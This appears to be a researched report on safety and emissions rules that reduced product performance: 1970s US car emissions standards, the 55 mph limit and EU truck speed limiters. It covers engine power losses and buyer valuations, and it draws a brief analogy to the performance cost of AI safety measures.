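# Safety and environmental rules that reduced product performance, and what they suggest for AI

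## Three rules that cost performance

Most safety and environmental rules for products add something, but a smaller group takes something away. Requiring seat belts in new cars raises the price a little but doesn't change how the cars drive. Limiting the flow of shower heads saves water but makes showers weaker. The weaker shower is a performance loss, which means something a product can no longer do, or does worse, because of a rule. The term doesn't include a higher price.

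Three well-documented performance losses come from road transport. US emissions standards weakened car engines in the 1970s. A national speed limit of 55 miles per hour slowed American drivers from 1974 to 1995. And since 1994 European law has required heavy trucks to have a device that limits them to 90 kilometres per hour (56 mph). All three bear on whether developers and customers will accept less capable AI systems for the sake of safety. But only the truck rule is a case of governments making vehicles slower for the public good.

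### The emissions standards

The U.S. *Clean Air Amendments of 1970* required the Environmental Protection Agency to limit pollution from new cars and set the size of the cuts. Carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons (mostly unburned fuel) had to fall by at least 90% from the levels allowed in model year 1970, starting with 1975 models. Nitrogen oxides had to fall by at least 90% from the average that the agency measured on 1971 cars, starting with 1976 models. The stated reason was danger to "public health or welfare". Manufacturers needed a certificate before they could sell a new model and risked a civil penalty of up to $10,000 for every car they sold without one. A new car had to stay within the limits for five years or 50,000 miles. The limits did not apply to cars already on the road.

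An emissions standard of this kind limits how much pollution a car may emit per mile and lets the manufacturer choose how to comply. Congress deliberately set the limits beyond what existing technology could achieve, to force the development of something better, and based them on health rather than cost, according to Chen, Abeles and colleagues (2004) in *Analysis of Auto Industry and Consumer Response to Regulations and Technological Change*, a study for California's air regulator. A manufacturer could request a one-year suspension if it had tried in good faith to comply and could show that the technology was not available. The law also provided for the National Academy of Sciences to report every six months on whether the targets were feasible.

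The manufacturers got their delay, and then more. The agency set milder interim limits for 1975, Congress put off the original ones again in 1977, and roughly a third of the petrol cars of model years 1981 and 1982 had waivers from the final carbon monoxide limit. The federal limits for new cars, in grams per mile, ran as follows in the figures that Chen and colleagues collected:

| Model year | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide | Nitrogen oxides |
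|---|---|---|---|
| Before any controls (typical emissions) | 8.7 | 90 | 3.4 |
| 1970 | 4.1 | 34 | no limit |
| 1974 | 3.0 | 28 | 3.1 |
| 1976, as first planned | 0.41 | 3.4 | 0.4 |
| 1976, in force | 1.5 | 15 | 3.1 |
| 1980 | 0.41 | 7.0 | 2.0 |
| 1981 | 0.41 | 3.4 | 1.0 |

The nitrogen oxide limit of 0.4 grams, which the original timetable had set for 1976, arrived in model year 1994.

This timetable doesn't mention horsepower. A car of any power was legal if its exhaust was clean enough, and engines lost power as a side effect of the methods available to makers in the early years. In a full-page newspaper advertisement of 1973, which Chen and colleagues reproduce, Chrysler warned readers that, as a side effect of the controls needed for 1976, their cars would not run as well. The industry's public objections to the standards were more about expense, worse fuel economy and worse drivability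 (how smoothly and reliably a car starts, idles and responds to the accelerator) than about whether the targets could be met.

### The 55 mph limit

The national speed limit was a response to an oil shortage. In November 1973, weeks after Arab producers cut off oil to the United States, President Richard Nixon proposed a limit of 50 mph for cars and 55 mph for trucks and buses. Congress chose 55 mph for all of them in the *Emergency Highway Energy Conservation Act* (1974), which Nixon signed on 2 January. The act's stated purpose was "to conserve fuel during periods of current and imminent fuel shortages". Because states set their own speed limits, Congress enforced the national limit through highway funding. From sixty days after the signing, the Secretary of Transportation could not approve any federally aided highway project in a state that let traffic go faster than 55 mph. In his *Statement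 on Signing the Emergency Highway Energy Conservation Act*, Nixon put the likely saving at nearly 200,000 barrels of fuel a day.

Congress meant the limit to lapse at the end of June 1975, or sooner if the President declared the shortage over, but then made it permanent. In the White House's *Statement by the President* (1975), President Gerald Ford welcomed the change because the limit had saved fuel and reduced road deaths. Safety was a later and less important motive than fuel. *Speed Limit 55* (1977), a report by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office, described the law as a fuel measure first and a safety measure second. Congress relaxed the limit for rural Interstate highways in 1987 and repealed it in 1995.

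This was a use limit, a rule on how people may use a product. Manufacturers did not have to change anything, so a car that could reach 100 mph in 1973 could still reach it in 1975, and drivers decided on every trip whether to obey. The law tied the states' highway money to the limit, and the states imposed it on drivers. The same Act also contains an equipment rule. Its fourth section requires most small powered aircraft to carry emergency locator transmitters, radio beacons that help searchers find a crashed plane. The beacons do not reduce how well the aircraft fly.

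### The truck speed limiter

*Council Directive 92/6/EEC* (1992) required heavy vehicles in Europe to have devices that limited their speed. The Council of the European Communities reasoned that a loaded truck needs a powerful engine to climb hills, but on a level road the same engine can push it to speeds for which its brakes and tyres are not fit. The devices had to hold goods vehicles above 12 tonnes to 90 km/h, and buses and coaches above 10 tonnes to 100 km/h. The Council wanted to make roads safer and to reduce fuel use, pollution, and wear on engines and tyres.

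The rule applied to vehicles first registered from 1 January 1994. Unlike the American emissions standards, it also applied to vehicles already in use. Owners of vehicles first registered from 1988 to 1993 had to have limiters fitted by the start of 1995, or by the start of 1996 if the vehicle never left its own country. Vehicles used by the armed forces, by emergency services or only for urban public services were exempt. The Council was concerned about cheating from the outset. It said limiters would serve "no purpose" unless they were good enough to rule out fraud, and it allowed only approved workshops to install them.

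Ten years later, the European Parliament and Council judged in *Directive 2002/85/EC* (2002) that limiters on the heaviest vehicles had improved road safety, and extended the requirement to all goods vehicles above 3.5 tonnes and to smaller buses. The extension applied first to vehicles new in 2005 and later to some recent older ones. Member states could exempt the lightest of these vehicles for up to three years if they were used only within the country.

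The EU is now revising that 3.5-tonne boundary. A battery can push an electric van over it when a diesel van that does the same work stays under. The Council of the EU, in a compromise text on the *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), calls the resulting cost unwarranted and would exempt electric vans of up to 4.25 tonnes. Trucks would remain under the cap. Three committees of the European Parliament backed the exemption in November 2026, and the full Parliament was expected to vote in December, according to The Brussels Times in *EU lawmakers back draft rules to boost electric cars and sharpen safety* (2026).

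A rule that requires added equipment can still take away performance, depending on what the equipment does. A limiter only stops the vehicle going faster, so the rule requiring it is a product cap, this report's term for a rule that limits what the product itself can do. Of the three rules, only this one deliberately reduces the performance of the machine itself. The reduction is narrow, since the truck keeps all its pulling power for hills and loses only the top of its speed range.

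### Separable and inherent hazards

The rules also address different kinds of harm, and this difference probably matters more for how each one turned out. Exhaust pollution is a separable hazard, meaning that technology can remove it without reducing performance. Carbon monoxide, for example, is a by-product of burning fuel, and a catalytic converter can turn most of it into carbon dioxide after it leaves the engine, without slowing the car.

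Crash energy is an inherent hazard, one that comes from the performance itself. The energy of a moving vehicle is half its mass times the square of its speed. A 40-tonne truck carries 12.5 million joules at 90 km/h and 15.4 million at 100 km/h, which is 23% more energy for 11% more speed. No device can let that truck travel at 100 km/h with the energy it has at 90. Technology can do a good deal to reduce the harm, since better brakes may prevent a crash and seat belts and crumple zones may make one survivable, but the truck still carries the same energy at a given speed. The Transportation Research Board (TRB), a research body of the US National Academies, links speed to injury by noting that slower traffic typically means a lower speed at impact.

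One complication is that people may not know, when they write a rule, whether technology can separate the harm from the performance. In the same 1973 advertisement, Chrysler said that no car company it knew of had found a way to meet both the 1975 and the 1976 standards. Chen and colleagues record that most manufacturers then met the interim 1975 limits with one kind of catalytic converter and the 1981 limits with a better kind. Congress had bet in 1970 that engineers could separate the harm from the performance, and they largely did, several years later than the law had first required.

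The other complication is the 55 mph limit, which falls under both headings because it had two purposes. As a safety rule, it limited crash energy. As a fuel rule, it limited fuel use, which depends on both speed and the car. Air resistance rises steeply with speed, so any given car burns more fuel at 70 mph than at 55, but an efficient car at 70 may burn less than an inefficient one at 55. Better engineering could therefore solve part of the fuel problem, and Congress soon set fuel economy standards for new cars as well.

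### Why the cases come up about AI

Developers make AI models safer in several ways, such as training them to refuse dangerous requests, and some of these measures may make a model worse at ordinary work. A capability penalty is the performance an AI system loses because of a safety measure. It is one kind of alignment tax, which LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* defines as the extra developer time, extra computing or lost performance that comes from making a system safe. Some technical papers use the term more narrowly. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026), for example, uses it only for the drop in a model's score on general tests after safety training.

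People disagree about whether developers and buyers would accept such a loss. Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, argued in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that customers who care about the missing ability will move to a rival whose model still has it. In a competitive market, he thought, even a 10% penalty might be too much unless someone enforces the same standards on everyone. According to the EA Forum's *Alignment tax*, the researcher Paul Christiano sees two ways to respond. People can accept the loss, through persuasion or agreement among competitors, or they can work to make it smaller. They also disagree about how large the loss has to be. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how researchers test models, advises them to measure safety and usefulness together and not to assume that improving one must reduce the other. The transport rules are relevant because they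 provide a record of what manufacturers and buyers did, which this debate mostly lacks. They bear most directly on Leike's exception, since each rule applied to competitors alike. They are much weaker evidence of what would happen to a single cautious firm whose rivals took fewer precautions.

### What each kind of evidence can show

The evidence comes in several forms, each with limits. Engine tests can show how much power a given control took, but not whether drivers minded. Prices and sales are closer to a measure of what buyers wanted, but Chen and colleagues could not separate the effect of emissions rules from the effects of oil shocks and recessions in the same years. Natural experiments, which compare places or periods that a rule change happened to treat differently, reduce that problem but don't eliminate it; TRB notes how hard it is to isolate speed from everything else that affects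 crashes. Comparisons between truck fleets with and without limiters may be skewed because careful firms may be more likely to choose limiters. Enforcement records prove that cheating occurred and give a minimum for how much. Tests of AI models measure the capability penalty on particular tasks, but not whether customers would accept it.

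## How much power emissions controls took from engines

Emissions controls reduced the power of American car engines in the 1970s, though by less than the advertised figures suggest. Measured the same way in both years, Cadillac's biggest engine lost about 9% of its horsepower between the 1970 and 1971 models. Its advertised horsepower fell 41%, mostly because Cadillac changed how it measured horsepower. Larger real losses followed, and by 1976 the most powerful version of one big Pontiac engine had lost a third of its power. By then makers were also building lighter cars with smaller engines to save fuel, so the average car's loss of power after 1975 is weak evidence about emissions controls.

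### How the controls worked

A petrol engine draws fuel and air into a cylinder, squeezes the mixture with a piston and lights it with a spark. The burning gas pushes the piston back down. Incomplete burning leaves carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons, so hotter and more thorough burning reduces them. But hotter burning also increases nitrogen oxides, which form when the nitrogen and oxygen in air combine at high temperature. Much of the engineering trouble of the 1970s came from this conflict.

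Carmakers began with cheap adjustments to their existing engines. The first exhaust controls appeared on 1966 models sold in California, according to *Case Study of the Innovation Process* (Dexter, 1979), a history of catalytic converters written for the US Department of Transportation. Chrysler delayed the spark and set the carburettor to mix less fuel with the air. General Motors (GM), Ford and American Motors made similar changes and added an air pump.

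The spark normally fires slightly before the piston reaches the top of its stroke, because the flame needs time to spread. With good timing, the pressure peaks just after the piston starts down, when it can do the most work. If the spark fires later, more of the fuel burns while the piston is moving down, so the gas pushes less hard and leaves the cylinder hotter. Leftover hydrocarbons keep burning in the hot exhaust, and the lower peak temperature in the cylinder reduces nitrogen oxides. But the extra heat in the exhaust is energy that no longer turns the wheels, so the car loses power and fuel economy.

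A leaner mixture contains less fuel for the same amount of air. The spare oxygen helps the fuel burn completely, which cuts carbon monoxide and, up to a point, hydrocarbons. But at full throttle each cylinder holds less fuel and so releases less energy. A very lean mixture also burns slowly or fails to light at all, which makes the car hesitate, surge or stall. Chrysler, however, later developed a "lean-burn" engine that Dexter credits with good performance and a fuel saving. It ran on 18 parts of air to one of fuel, when about 15 to one was normal, and depended on an electronic system that timed each spark.

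The air pump blew fresh air into the hot exhaust so that more of the leftover fuel burned there. It did not change combustion in the cylinders, but it reduced the engine's output by the power needed to turn the pump.

Exhaust gas recirculation spread with the first federal limit on nitrogen oxides, in model year 1973. It feeds some of the exhaust back into the cylinders. This gas has already burned, so it adds no energy, but it absorbs heat and lowers the peak temperature. It also slows the flame and displaces some of the fresh mixture. Most systems shut off the recirculation at full throttle, so it probably reduced drivability and fuel economy more than peak horsepower. According to Dexter, most cars of 1973 combined recirculation with a later spark, and both fuel economy and drivability got worse.

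The oxidation catalysts used in 1975 catalytic converters reduced carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons but not nitrogen oxides. A converter slightly obstructs the exhaust, which can reduce engine power. Converters had already caused a larger loss of power indirectly, through changes in fuel.

### What lower compression cost

Lead ruins catalysts, so cars with catalytic converters need unleaded petrol. Refiners had added lead to raise petrol's octane rating, which measures how much an engine can compress the fuel before it ignites by itself. This early ignition, called knock, can damage an engine. With lower-octane fuel, carmakers had to reduce the compression ratio, which is the cylinder's volume with the piston at the bottom divided by its volume with the piston at the top.

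In 1970 GM decided to adapt its 1971 cars to low-lead and unleaded petrol. The other Detroit carmakers followed, and compression fell on almost all 1971 models, according to the car news site Carscoops. The average compression ratio for US cars fell from 9.5 in 1969 to 8.7 in 1971 and an estimated 8.2 in 1973, according to *The Gasoline Crisis*, a 1973 article in the trade magazine Automotive Fleet. The reduction therefore began about four years before most drivers got the catalytic converters that required it.

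A textbook formula gives the rough size of the loss. In an ideal engine, where the fuel burns instantly and no heat escapes, the share of the heat that becomes work is:

efficiency = 1 − r^(1−γ)

Here r is the compression ratio. The Greek letter γ (gamma) stands for a property of the gas, the ratio of its heat capacity at constant pressure to its heat capacity at constant volume. For air at room temperature it is about 1.4. The formula then gives:

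- at a ratio of 10, 1 − 10^(−0.4) = 1 − 0.398, or 60.2%
- at a ratio of 8.5, 1 − 8.5^(−0.4) = 1 − 0.425, or 57.5%

The second efficiency figure is about 4.4% lower than the first in relative terms, so an engine that burns the same amount of fuel on every stroke should lose about 4.4% of its power. By the same calculation, the fall in the national average compression ratio from 9.5 to 8.2 implies a 4.1% loss.

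Real engines turn much less of their fuel into work than the formula predicts. The hot gas in a working cylinder has a gamma nearer 1.3, which lowers the two efficiencies to 49.9% and 47.4% and raises the relative loss to 5.0%. Friction raises the relative loss further because it takes roughly the same amount of power at either compression ratio, so a given loss inside the cylinder is a larger share of the power that reaches the crankshaft. Heat also escapes through the cylinder walls, and the flame takes time to cross the cylinder. Makers often changed other parts of the engine in the same year as well. The formula can help judge whether a claimed loss is plausible, but it can't predict what any particular car lost.

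Engineers tested the change on cars in two ways. Morris, Rogers and Poskitt (1971), in *1971 Cars and the "New" Gasolines*, a paper from the chemical company Du Pont, compared the acceleration and fuel economy of eight matched pairs of cars, each with one car from 1970 and one from 1971. Models one year apart tend to have similar weights and shapes, so the new engines and fuels should account for most of any difference within a pair. Gumbleton, Niepoth and Currie (1976), in *Effect of Energy and Emission Constraints on Compression Ratio*, instead varied the compression ratio itself, using six vehicles. Three were mid-sized cars with 350-cubic-inch engines and three were small cars with 151-cubic-inch engines, with ratios of 7.4, 8.3 and 9.2 in each group. All six had to meet the 1977 federal emissions limits.

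Gumbleton and colleagues examined whether the country would save energy by making higher-octane petrol and raising compression again. By the ideal formula, an engine with a compression ratio of 9.2 is nearly 7% more efficient than one at 7.4, but they found no overall case for the change after counting the energy refineries lose in making the better fuel. In *The Effect of Emission Standards and Gasoline Quality on Fuel Consumption*, Cantwell, Kinnear and Russell (1975) used tests of 34 cars and the oil industry's estimates of refinery energy to calculate that the best grade of unleaded petrol would save only 2% of crude oil compared with the grade then on sale. Refiners would have had to invest up to $20 billion to make it. Individual drivers did lose some power and fuel economy to lower compression, but better fuel could not restore them cheaply.

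### Gross and net horsepower

Advertised horsepower fell by much more than 4 or 5%, because carmakers changed how they measured it at the same time. Until 1971 most of them advertised gross horsepower, the output of a bare engine on a test stand, with ideal spark timing, an open exhaust and no alternator or water pump. Net horsepower is the output with the standard exhaust, accessories and timing, so it is closer to what the engine delivers in the car. Both figures exclude losses in the gearbox and axle.

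The gap between gross and net horsepower ratings could be large even without emissions controls. *Understanding Gross Versus Net Horsepower Ratings*, an article on the car history site Ate Up With Motor, lists Chevrolet's small V8 of 1955 at 162 gross horsepower and 137 net, a 15% drop for an engine with no exhaust controls. Other engines had gaps as small as 5% or larger than 25%, so no formula converts one rating into the other.

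Gross ratings were also unreliable. Makers exaggerated the power of ordinary engines because horsepower sold cars. By the mid-1960s they often understated the power of their strongest engines, because some drag-racing classes depended on advertised horsepower, insurers charged heavily for fast cars, and GM worried about safety campaigners. GM limited most of its cars to one gross horsepower for every ten pounds of weight, so Pontiac rated nearly the same engine at 325 horsepower in the lighter Firebird and 360 in the heavier GTO. California then passed a law that allowed only net ratings in advertisements and manuals for 1972 and later models. Many makers listed both gross and net ratings for 1971, then used only net ratings in every state.

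Cadillac's 500-cubic-inch engine shows how much the switch from gross to net ratings could exaggerate a loss. Cadillac rated it at 400 gross horsepower in 1970 and 235 net in 1971. But the 1971 engine's gross rating was 365, so the loss on the same measure was 35 horsepower, or about 9%.

Even so, 9% may be too low. A gross test measures the loss from lower compression, but it misses the power lost to a later spark or an air pump because it uses ideal spark timing and leaves off the accessories. Cadillac never published a net rating for the 1970 engine, but Ate Up With Motor guesses that it would have been 275 to 285 horsepower. If that guess is right, the engine as installed lost between 15% and 18% of its power. The true loss for this engine is probably between 9% and 18%.

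The switch to net ratings makes later comparisons easier. The most powerful version of Pontiac's 455-cubic-inch V8 made 310 net horsepower in 1973 and 200 in 1976, a real fall of 35%. Part of that fall may reflect which versions Pontiac kept on sale, since the figures are for the strongest one available each year. Ford advertised its 302-cubic-inch V8 at up to 306 horsepower in the 1960s, and by 1979 the engine made less than 140. That comparison exaggerates the loss because the earlier figure is a gross rating for a sporty version, while the 1979 figure is for a different, everyday engine.

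### What road and fuel tests found

Drivers notice acceleration more than rated horsepower, and acceleration depends on weight as well as power. Automotive Fleet reported that a typical full-size sedan went from about 3,550 pounds in 1965 to 4,275 in 1973, while its acceleration fell by almost 12%. Two-thirds of that loss had happened by 1968, when compression was still high and exhaust controls were few. Much of the added weight came later, from air conditioning, safety equipment and stronger bumpers.

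Between 1968 and 1971 the sedan's acceleration held steady, although the car gained 400 pounds and its compression ratio fell. Makers had started to replace the usual 300-cubic-inch V8 with a 350, which maintained performance but used more fuel, and mileage was 15% below the 1965 level. To accelerate equally well with 11% more weight, the car needed about 11% more power, which it got from an engine 17% larger. This implies that power per cubic inch fell by roughly 5%, close to what the compression formula predicts.

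Because makers could trade fuel for power in this way, fuel economy is a useful but imperfect second measure of how much the controls reduced engine performance. A late spark reduces both power and fuel economy, but a leaner mixture can reduce peak power while saving fuel.

Cantwell and colleagues put six cars from 1970, 22 from 1974 and 22 from 1975 through the government's city and highway tests and added published results for other cars. They found that average fuel economy fell by 14% from 1967 to 1974 and that makers recovered about half of this loss in 1975, which would be a gain of about 8% over 1974. Austin and Hellman (1974), in *Fuel Economy of the 1975 Models*, found a larger gain. In official test results from 13 manufacturers, fuel economy was 13.8% higher in 1975 than in 1974, with the mix of models held constant. The results may differ because the studies used different sets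 of cars.

Fuel economy improved in 1975, even though that year's limits on hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide were about half those of 1974. Austin and Hellman attributed 11.5 points of the 13.8-point gain to better emissions controls and engine tuning. GM's fuel economy rose 28%, which they credited to its oxidation catalysts. Because the catalysts cleaned the exhaust, GM could return its engines to settings that burned fuel more efficiently.

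The industry had disagreed about this two years earlier. GM's president, Edward Cole, expected catalysts to save fuel for this reason, according to Automotive Fleet. But in Ford's trials, fuel economy was 3.9% worse than in ordinary 1973 cars for 26 cars with converters in California, and 8.7% worse for 12 in Michigan. The 1975 results supported Cole, at least under the milder limits that applied that year.

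Removing the controls is a more direct way to measure their effect. In *An Investigation of Fuel Economy Potential of Six 1976 Model Vehicles*, Fleming and Campbell (1977) tested 18 cars, three of each of six popular models, as the factory had set them up. They then removed or disabled the controls, retuned each engine for the best fuel economy that still gave acceptable drivability, and tested the cars again. Fuel economy improved by 8.6% on average, ranging from 4.3% for the Dodge Dart to 14.1% for the Chevrolet Nova. The best settings had an earlier spark at every speed and usually a leaner mixture.

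They also put the catalytic converter back on one retuned car of each model, which shows where the remaining cost lay. The following figures are averages for those six cars, in grams per mile:

| Pollutant | Retuned, no converter | Retuned, with converter | Federal limit for 1976 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 2.09 | 0.68 | 1.5 |
| Carbon monoxide | 6.23 | 2.74 | 15 |
| Nitrogen oxides | 6.57 | 6.63 | 3.1 |

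The converter brought hydrocarbons well below the limit and made no statistically significant difference to fuel economy. Nitrogen oxides stayed at more than twice the limit. So by 1976, most of the loss in fuel economy in these cars came from controlling nitrogen oxides, which the catalysts of the time could not remove.

The penalty also seems to have been shrinking. Bartlesville Energy Research Center's *Investigation of the fuel economy potential of three late-model automobiles*, an earlier study from the same government laboratory, found possible fuel economy gains of 11% to 40%, depending on the control system and the driving cycle. Bechtold and Fleming (1977), in *An Investigation of Fuel Economy Potential of Four 1977-Model Vehicles*, retuned the mixture and spark on four models from the following year and gained only 4.1%. The studies used different cars and their procedures weren't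 identical, so the trend is suggestive at best. All of these tests measured fuel, so they don't show how much horsepower a car would have regained.

### Why the average car lost power after 1975

The best long-run figures come from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which has collected data on every new model of car and light truck since 1975. The average new vehicle had 137 horsepower in 1975, 102 in 1981 and 258 in 2024, according to the agency's annual report on vehicle technology (EPA, 2026). The agency's other data suggest that something besides emissions rules explains at least part of the 26% fall between 1975 and 1981.

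| Model year | Horsepower | Weight (pounds) | Horsepower per 1,000 pounds | Engine size (cubic inches) | Seconds from 0 to 60 mph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 137 | 4,060 | 33.7 | 293 | no figure |
| 1980 | 104 | 3,228 | 32.2 | 196 | 15.6 |
| 1985 | 114 | 3,271 | 34.9 | 189 | 14.1 |
| 1990 | 135 | 3,426 | 39.4 | 185 | 11.5 |
| 1995 | 158 | 3,613 | 43.7 | 196 | 10.1 |
| 2024 | 258 | 4,354 | 59.3 | 159 | 7.5 |

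The average vehicle lost 21% of its weight between 1975 and 1981, while its power-to-weight ratio fell by only 5% or 6%. EPA thinks that fuel economy standards and higher petrol prices probably drove the weight reduction. The first national fuel economy standards applied to 1978 cars, and oil prices rose sharply in 1973 and again in 1979. A lighter car needs less power for the same performance, and a smaller engine uses less fuel, so carmakers would have had good reason to cut horsepower even without exhaust rules.

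Engine power fell between 1975 and 1980 mainly because carmakers fitted smaller engines. Average engine size fell by a third over this period, and much of the change came between the 1979 and 1980 models, when four- and six-cylinder engines replaced many V8s. Meanwhile, power per cubic inch rose by about 15%, from 0.47 to 0.54 horsepower. It should have dropped if tighter emissions limits had been the main cause of the fall in power. Part of the rise may only reflect the switch to small engines, which tend to produce more power for their size, so it doesn't prove that emissions rules had no effect on power in these years.

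Acceleration did get worse for a time. EPA calculates that the average 0-to-60 time in 2024 was 45% lower than in 1978, which implies that it was about 13.6 seconds in 1978 and rose by about two seconds by 1980, while V8s were disappearing.

The agency's series also starts too late to capture the first losses. Its 1975 figure of 137 horsepower comes from engines whose makers had already lowered compression, delayed the spark and added exhaust gas recirculation. The series is therefore a poor estimate of the total power lost to emissions controls, because it leaves out these early losses and includes later ones that had other causes.

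### How engineers recovered the power

In 1975, Cantwell and colleagues projected that stricter limits would significantly reduce fuel economy further. They concluded that the full limits in the 1970 law would apparently stop the industry from reaching the 40% improvement that the government had asked for. Average fuel economy then rose by 47% between 1975 and 1980, from 13.1 to 19.2 miles per gallon in EPA's figures. This wasn't a fair test of the forecast, because cars had become much lighter and Congress had postponed the strictest limits. But the forecast also assumed something close to the existing technology, which soon changed.

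The new device was the three-way catalyst, which contains the metals platinum and rhodium and removes nitrogen oxides as well as carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons. Carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons need to gain oxygen to become harmless, and nitrogen oxides need to lose it, so the nitrogen oxides can supply the oxygen that the other two need. This works only in a narrow range of air-fuel mixtures. If the engine gets too much air, the carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons react with the spare oxygen instead, and the nitrogen oxides pass through. If it gets too much fuel, there isn't enough oxygen to deal with the carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons. Dexter puts the right mixture at about 14.5 parts of air to one of fuel.

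An ordinary carburettor could not hold the mixture that steady, so the catalyst needed electronic control. A sensor measures the oxygen left in the exhaust, and a small computer uses the reading to adjust the fuel supply. This cycle repeats many times as the car drives. The catalyst maker Engelhard, the parts maker Bosch and the car makers Volvo and Saab developed the first system of this kind to go on sale. A year or so earlier, a GM vice president had called the three-way converter "a theoretical possibility".

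In June 1976 California's air regulator published results for four Volvos with the new system. Adjusted for 50,000 miles of wear, they averaged 0.20 grams per mile of hydrocarbons, 2.8 of carbon monoxide and 0.17 of nitrogen oxides, all within the limits first planned for 1976. The cars also went further on a gallon than the dirtier 1976 Volvos sold in other states. Dexter reports that this was because the catalyst treated nitrogen oxides in the exhaust, so Volvo could remove the exhaust gas recirculation and late spark timing.

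Critics in the industry reasonably objected that the oxygen sensor needed replacing every 15,000 miles, that the system relied on fuel injection, which cost $150 more than a carburettor, and that it had worked only on a four-cylinder engine. Ford and GM avoided the expense of fuel injection by using an electronically controlled carburettor, and makers had extended the system to six- and eight-cylinder cars by about 1979. GM fitted the system to some small 1978 models for California at a cost of $165 to $185 per car. It dropped exhaust gas recirculation and the late spark on these cars and said that its Pontiac Sunbird performed better. Not every maker could drop both, and Ford planned to keep recirculation on some larger cars, under electronic control. Fleming and Campbell had suggested in 1977 that computer-controlled spark timing and more precise recirculation might reduce nitrogen oxides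 with less harm to fuel economy.

Fuel injection replaced the carburettor during the 1980s. It sprays a measured amount of fuel, and later versions do this separately for each cylinder. This reduced a problem with carburettors, which could give some cylinders too much fuel and others too little. Fleming and Campbell thought this uneven supply probably caused the high carbon monoxide emissions from their retuned Chevrolet Impalas. According to EPA, 96% of new vehicles had carburettors in 1975, 56% in 1985 and 2% in 1990, and tightening emissions standards were an important reason for the change. According to Ate Up With Motor, net horsepower began to rise again as electronic injection spread.

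By 1985 the average new vehicle had more power for its weight than in 1975. By 1990 it had almost as much total power as in 1975, from an engine 37% smaller. The federal limit on nitrogen oxides for cars fell by about two-thirds over those fifteen years. Average power kept rising after the limit tightened again in 1994, reaching 181 horsepower by 2000.

Drivers may still have lost power in the long run even though engines returned to the 1975 level, because engines would have improved in the meantime without emissions rules. EPA's averages show power per cubic inch growing by about 0.013 horsepower a year from 1975 to 1985, compared with about 0.022 a year from 1975 to 2024. Emissions work may have held engines back in that first decade, but makers were also concentrating on fuel economy, and the averages don't separate the two effects.

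## What car prices and sales show about buyers

Engine tests measured how much performance cars lost to emissions controls. The best evidence of how much drivers minded comes from what people paid for cars and which cars they bought. It suggests that buyers valued the performance they lost to the first controls of the 1970s at more than they paid for the equipment, and that later controls cost them much less. Both barely affected total car sales. The same rules applied to every new car, so a buyer who disliked the new models could only keep an old car, buy a used one or buy before the rules changed.

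### How to price a loss that nobody pays for

The price of a new car includes the cost of its catalytic converter, but not the loss to the driver when the engine hesitates on cold mornings. Economists value that loss by estimating how much money would compensate the driver for it. They can't observe this amount, so they infer it from which cars people choose.

The older method is hedonic pricing, which treats a car as a bundle of features and uses the prices of many models to estimate what each feature adds:

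price = a + b × horsepower + c × weight + (other features)

Here b is the extra price of one more horsepower when everything else stays the same. Suppose two cars differ only in that one has 20 more horsepower and costs $400 more. Then b is $20, and if a rule reduces a car's power by 15 horsepower, the buyer loses power worth $300.

The data usually record physical features such as weight and horsepower, while buyers care about acceleration, comfort and reliability. *New and Used Automobiles* (Gordon, 1990) describes how GM made its full-sized cars about 740 pounds lighter in 1977, with the same horsepower and slightly more room inside. A hedonic equation that counts weight as a good feature would rate the new cars as worse. But *Consumer Reports* tested one and found that it used less fuel and was no less comfortable or roomy.

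The effects of emissions rules are harder to measure, because hedonic pricing can't detect a change that affects every model at once. If every car of a certain year hesitates, buyers can't pay more for one that runs smoothly. Gordon's hedonic price index for new cars rose by 8.0% a year from 1970 to 1983, while the official consumer price index for them rose by 5.0%. Part of the gap may come from pollution equipment, which the official statisticians count as an improvement in quality and subtract from the price increase. Drivers whose cars ran worse because of the equipment might not have considered it an improvement. Used-car prices help somewhat, since cars from before and after a rule are on sale together, but researchers then have to separate the effect of the rule from the effects of age and wear.

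Newer studies start from sales as well as prices. Lin and Linn (2019), in *Environmental Regulation and Product Attributes*, assume that each buyer chooses the car with the highest value of

U = αp + β₁m + β₂x + β₃z + ε

where p is the price, m is fuel economy, x is a related feature such as horsepower, z is any other feature and ε is the buyer's personal taste. Because people dislike paying, α is negative. The most a buyer would pay for one more unit of x is −β₂/α. If one more horsepower adds 0.002 to U and one more dollar takes away 0.0001, for example, a horsepower is worth $20.

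Cars with attractive features missing from the data tend to cost more and still sell well, which can make buyers seem less sensitive to price than they are. Lin and Linn correct for this using the physical size and engine size of competing cars. These sizes should affect what a maker can charge, but not how good its own car is. They then treat any sales that price, fuel economy, horsepower and weight can't explain as a sign of "residual quality", which covers everything else from cargo space to reliability.

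Both methods rely on buyers noticing a feature before they pay. A short test drive would reveal slow acceleration, but perhaps not a tendency to stall in winter. Both also measure only what buyers want at the time, and a rise in petrol prices can make people care less about power within months.

### What the first controls cost drivers

*The Nonpecuniary Costs of Automobile Emissions Standards* (Bresnahan and Yao, 1985) gave the first statistical estimate of the performance drivers lost because of the standards for model years 1972 to 1981. The nonpecuniary, or nonmonetary, loss it examined was in what the industry called drivability.

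They used EPA's list of test cars to build a detailed record of which cars used which emissions technology. *Environmental Change and Hedonic Cost Functions for Automobiles* (Berry, Kortum and Pakes, 1996) reuses the record and describes its five categories: no special technology, an oxidation catalyst, a three-way catalyst, a three-way catalyst with electronic feedback, and fuel injection. The record makes it possible to separate the effect of a technology from the effect of a model year, at least in years when makers were using more than one technology.

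Bresnahan and Yao found that lost performance was the largest of three costs of the first emissions standards of the 1970s, ahead of pollution equipment and extra fuel. An estimate that counted only equipment and fuel would have missed over a third of the total. Later standards were much cheaper than people had believed, because better technology let carmakers improve their cars while cutting emissions.

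In 1975, catalysts began to replace some of the engine adjustments that had made cars run worse. *Effect of Emissions Regulation on Vehicle Attributes, Cost, and Price* (Chen, Abeles and colleagues, 2004), a case study from the University of California, Davis, cites Bresnahan and Yao's estimate that the 1975 catalysts saved buyers a net $310 per car. Another estimate put the saving at $65. By either estimate, the stricter standard left drivers slightly better off than the milder one before it, not counting any benefit from cleaner air.

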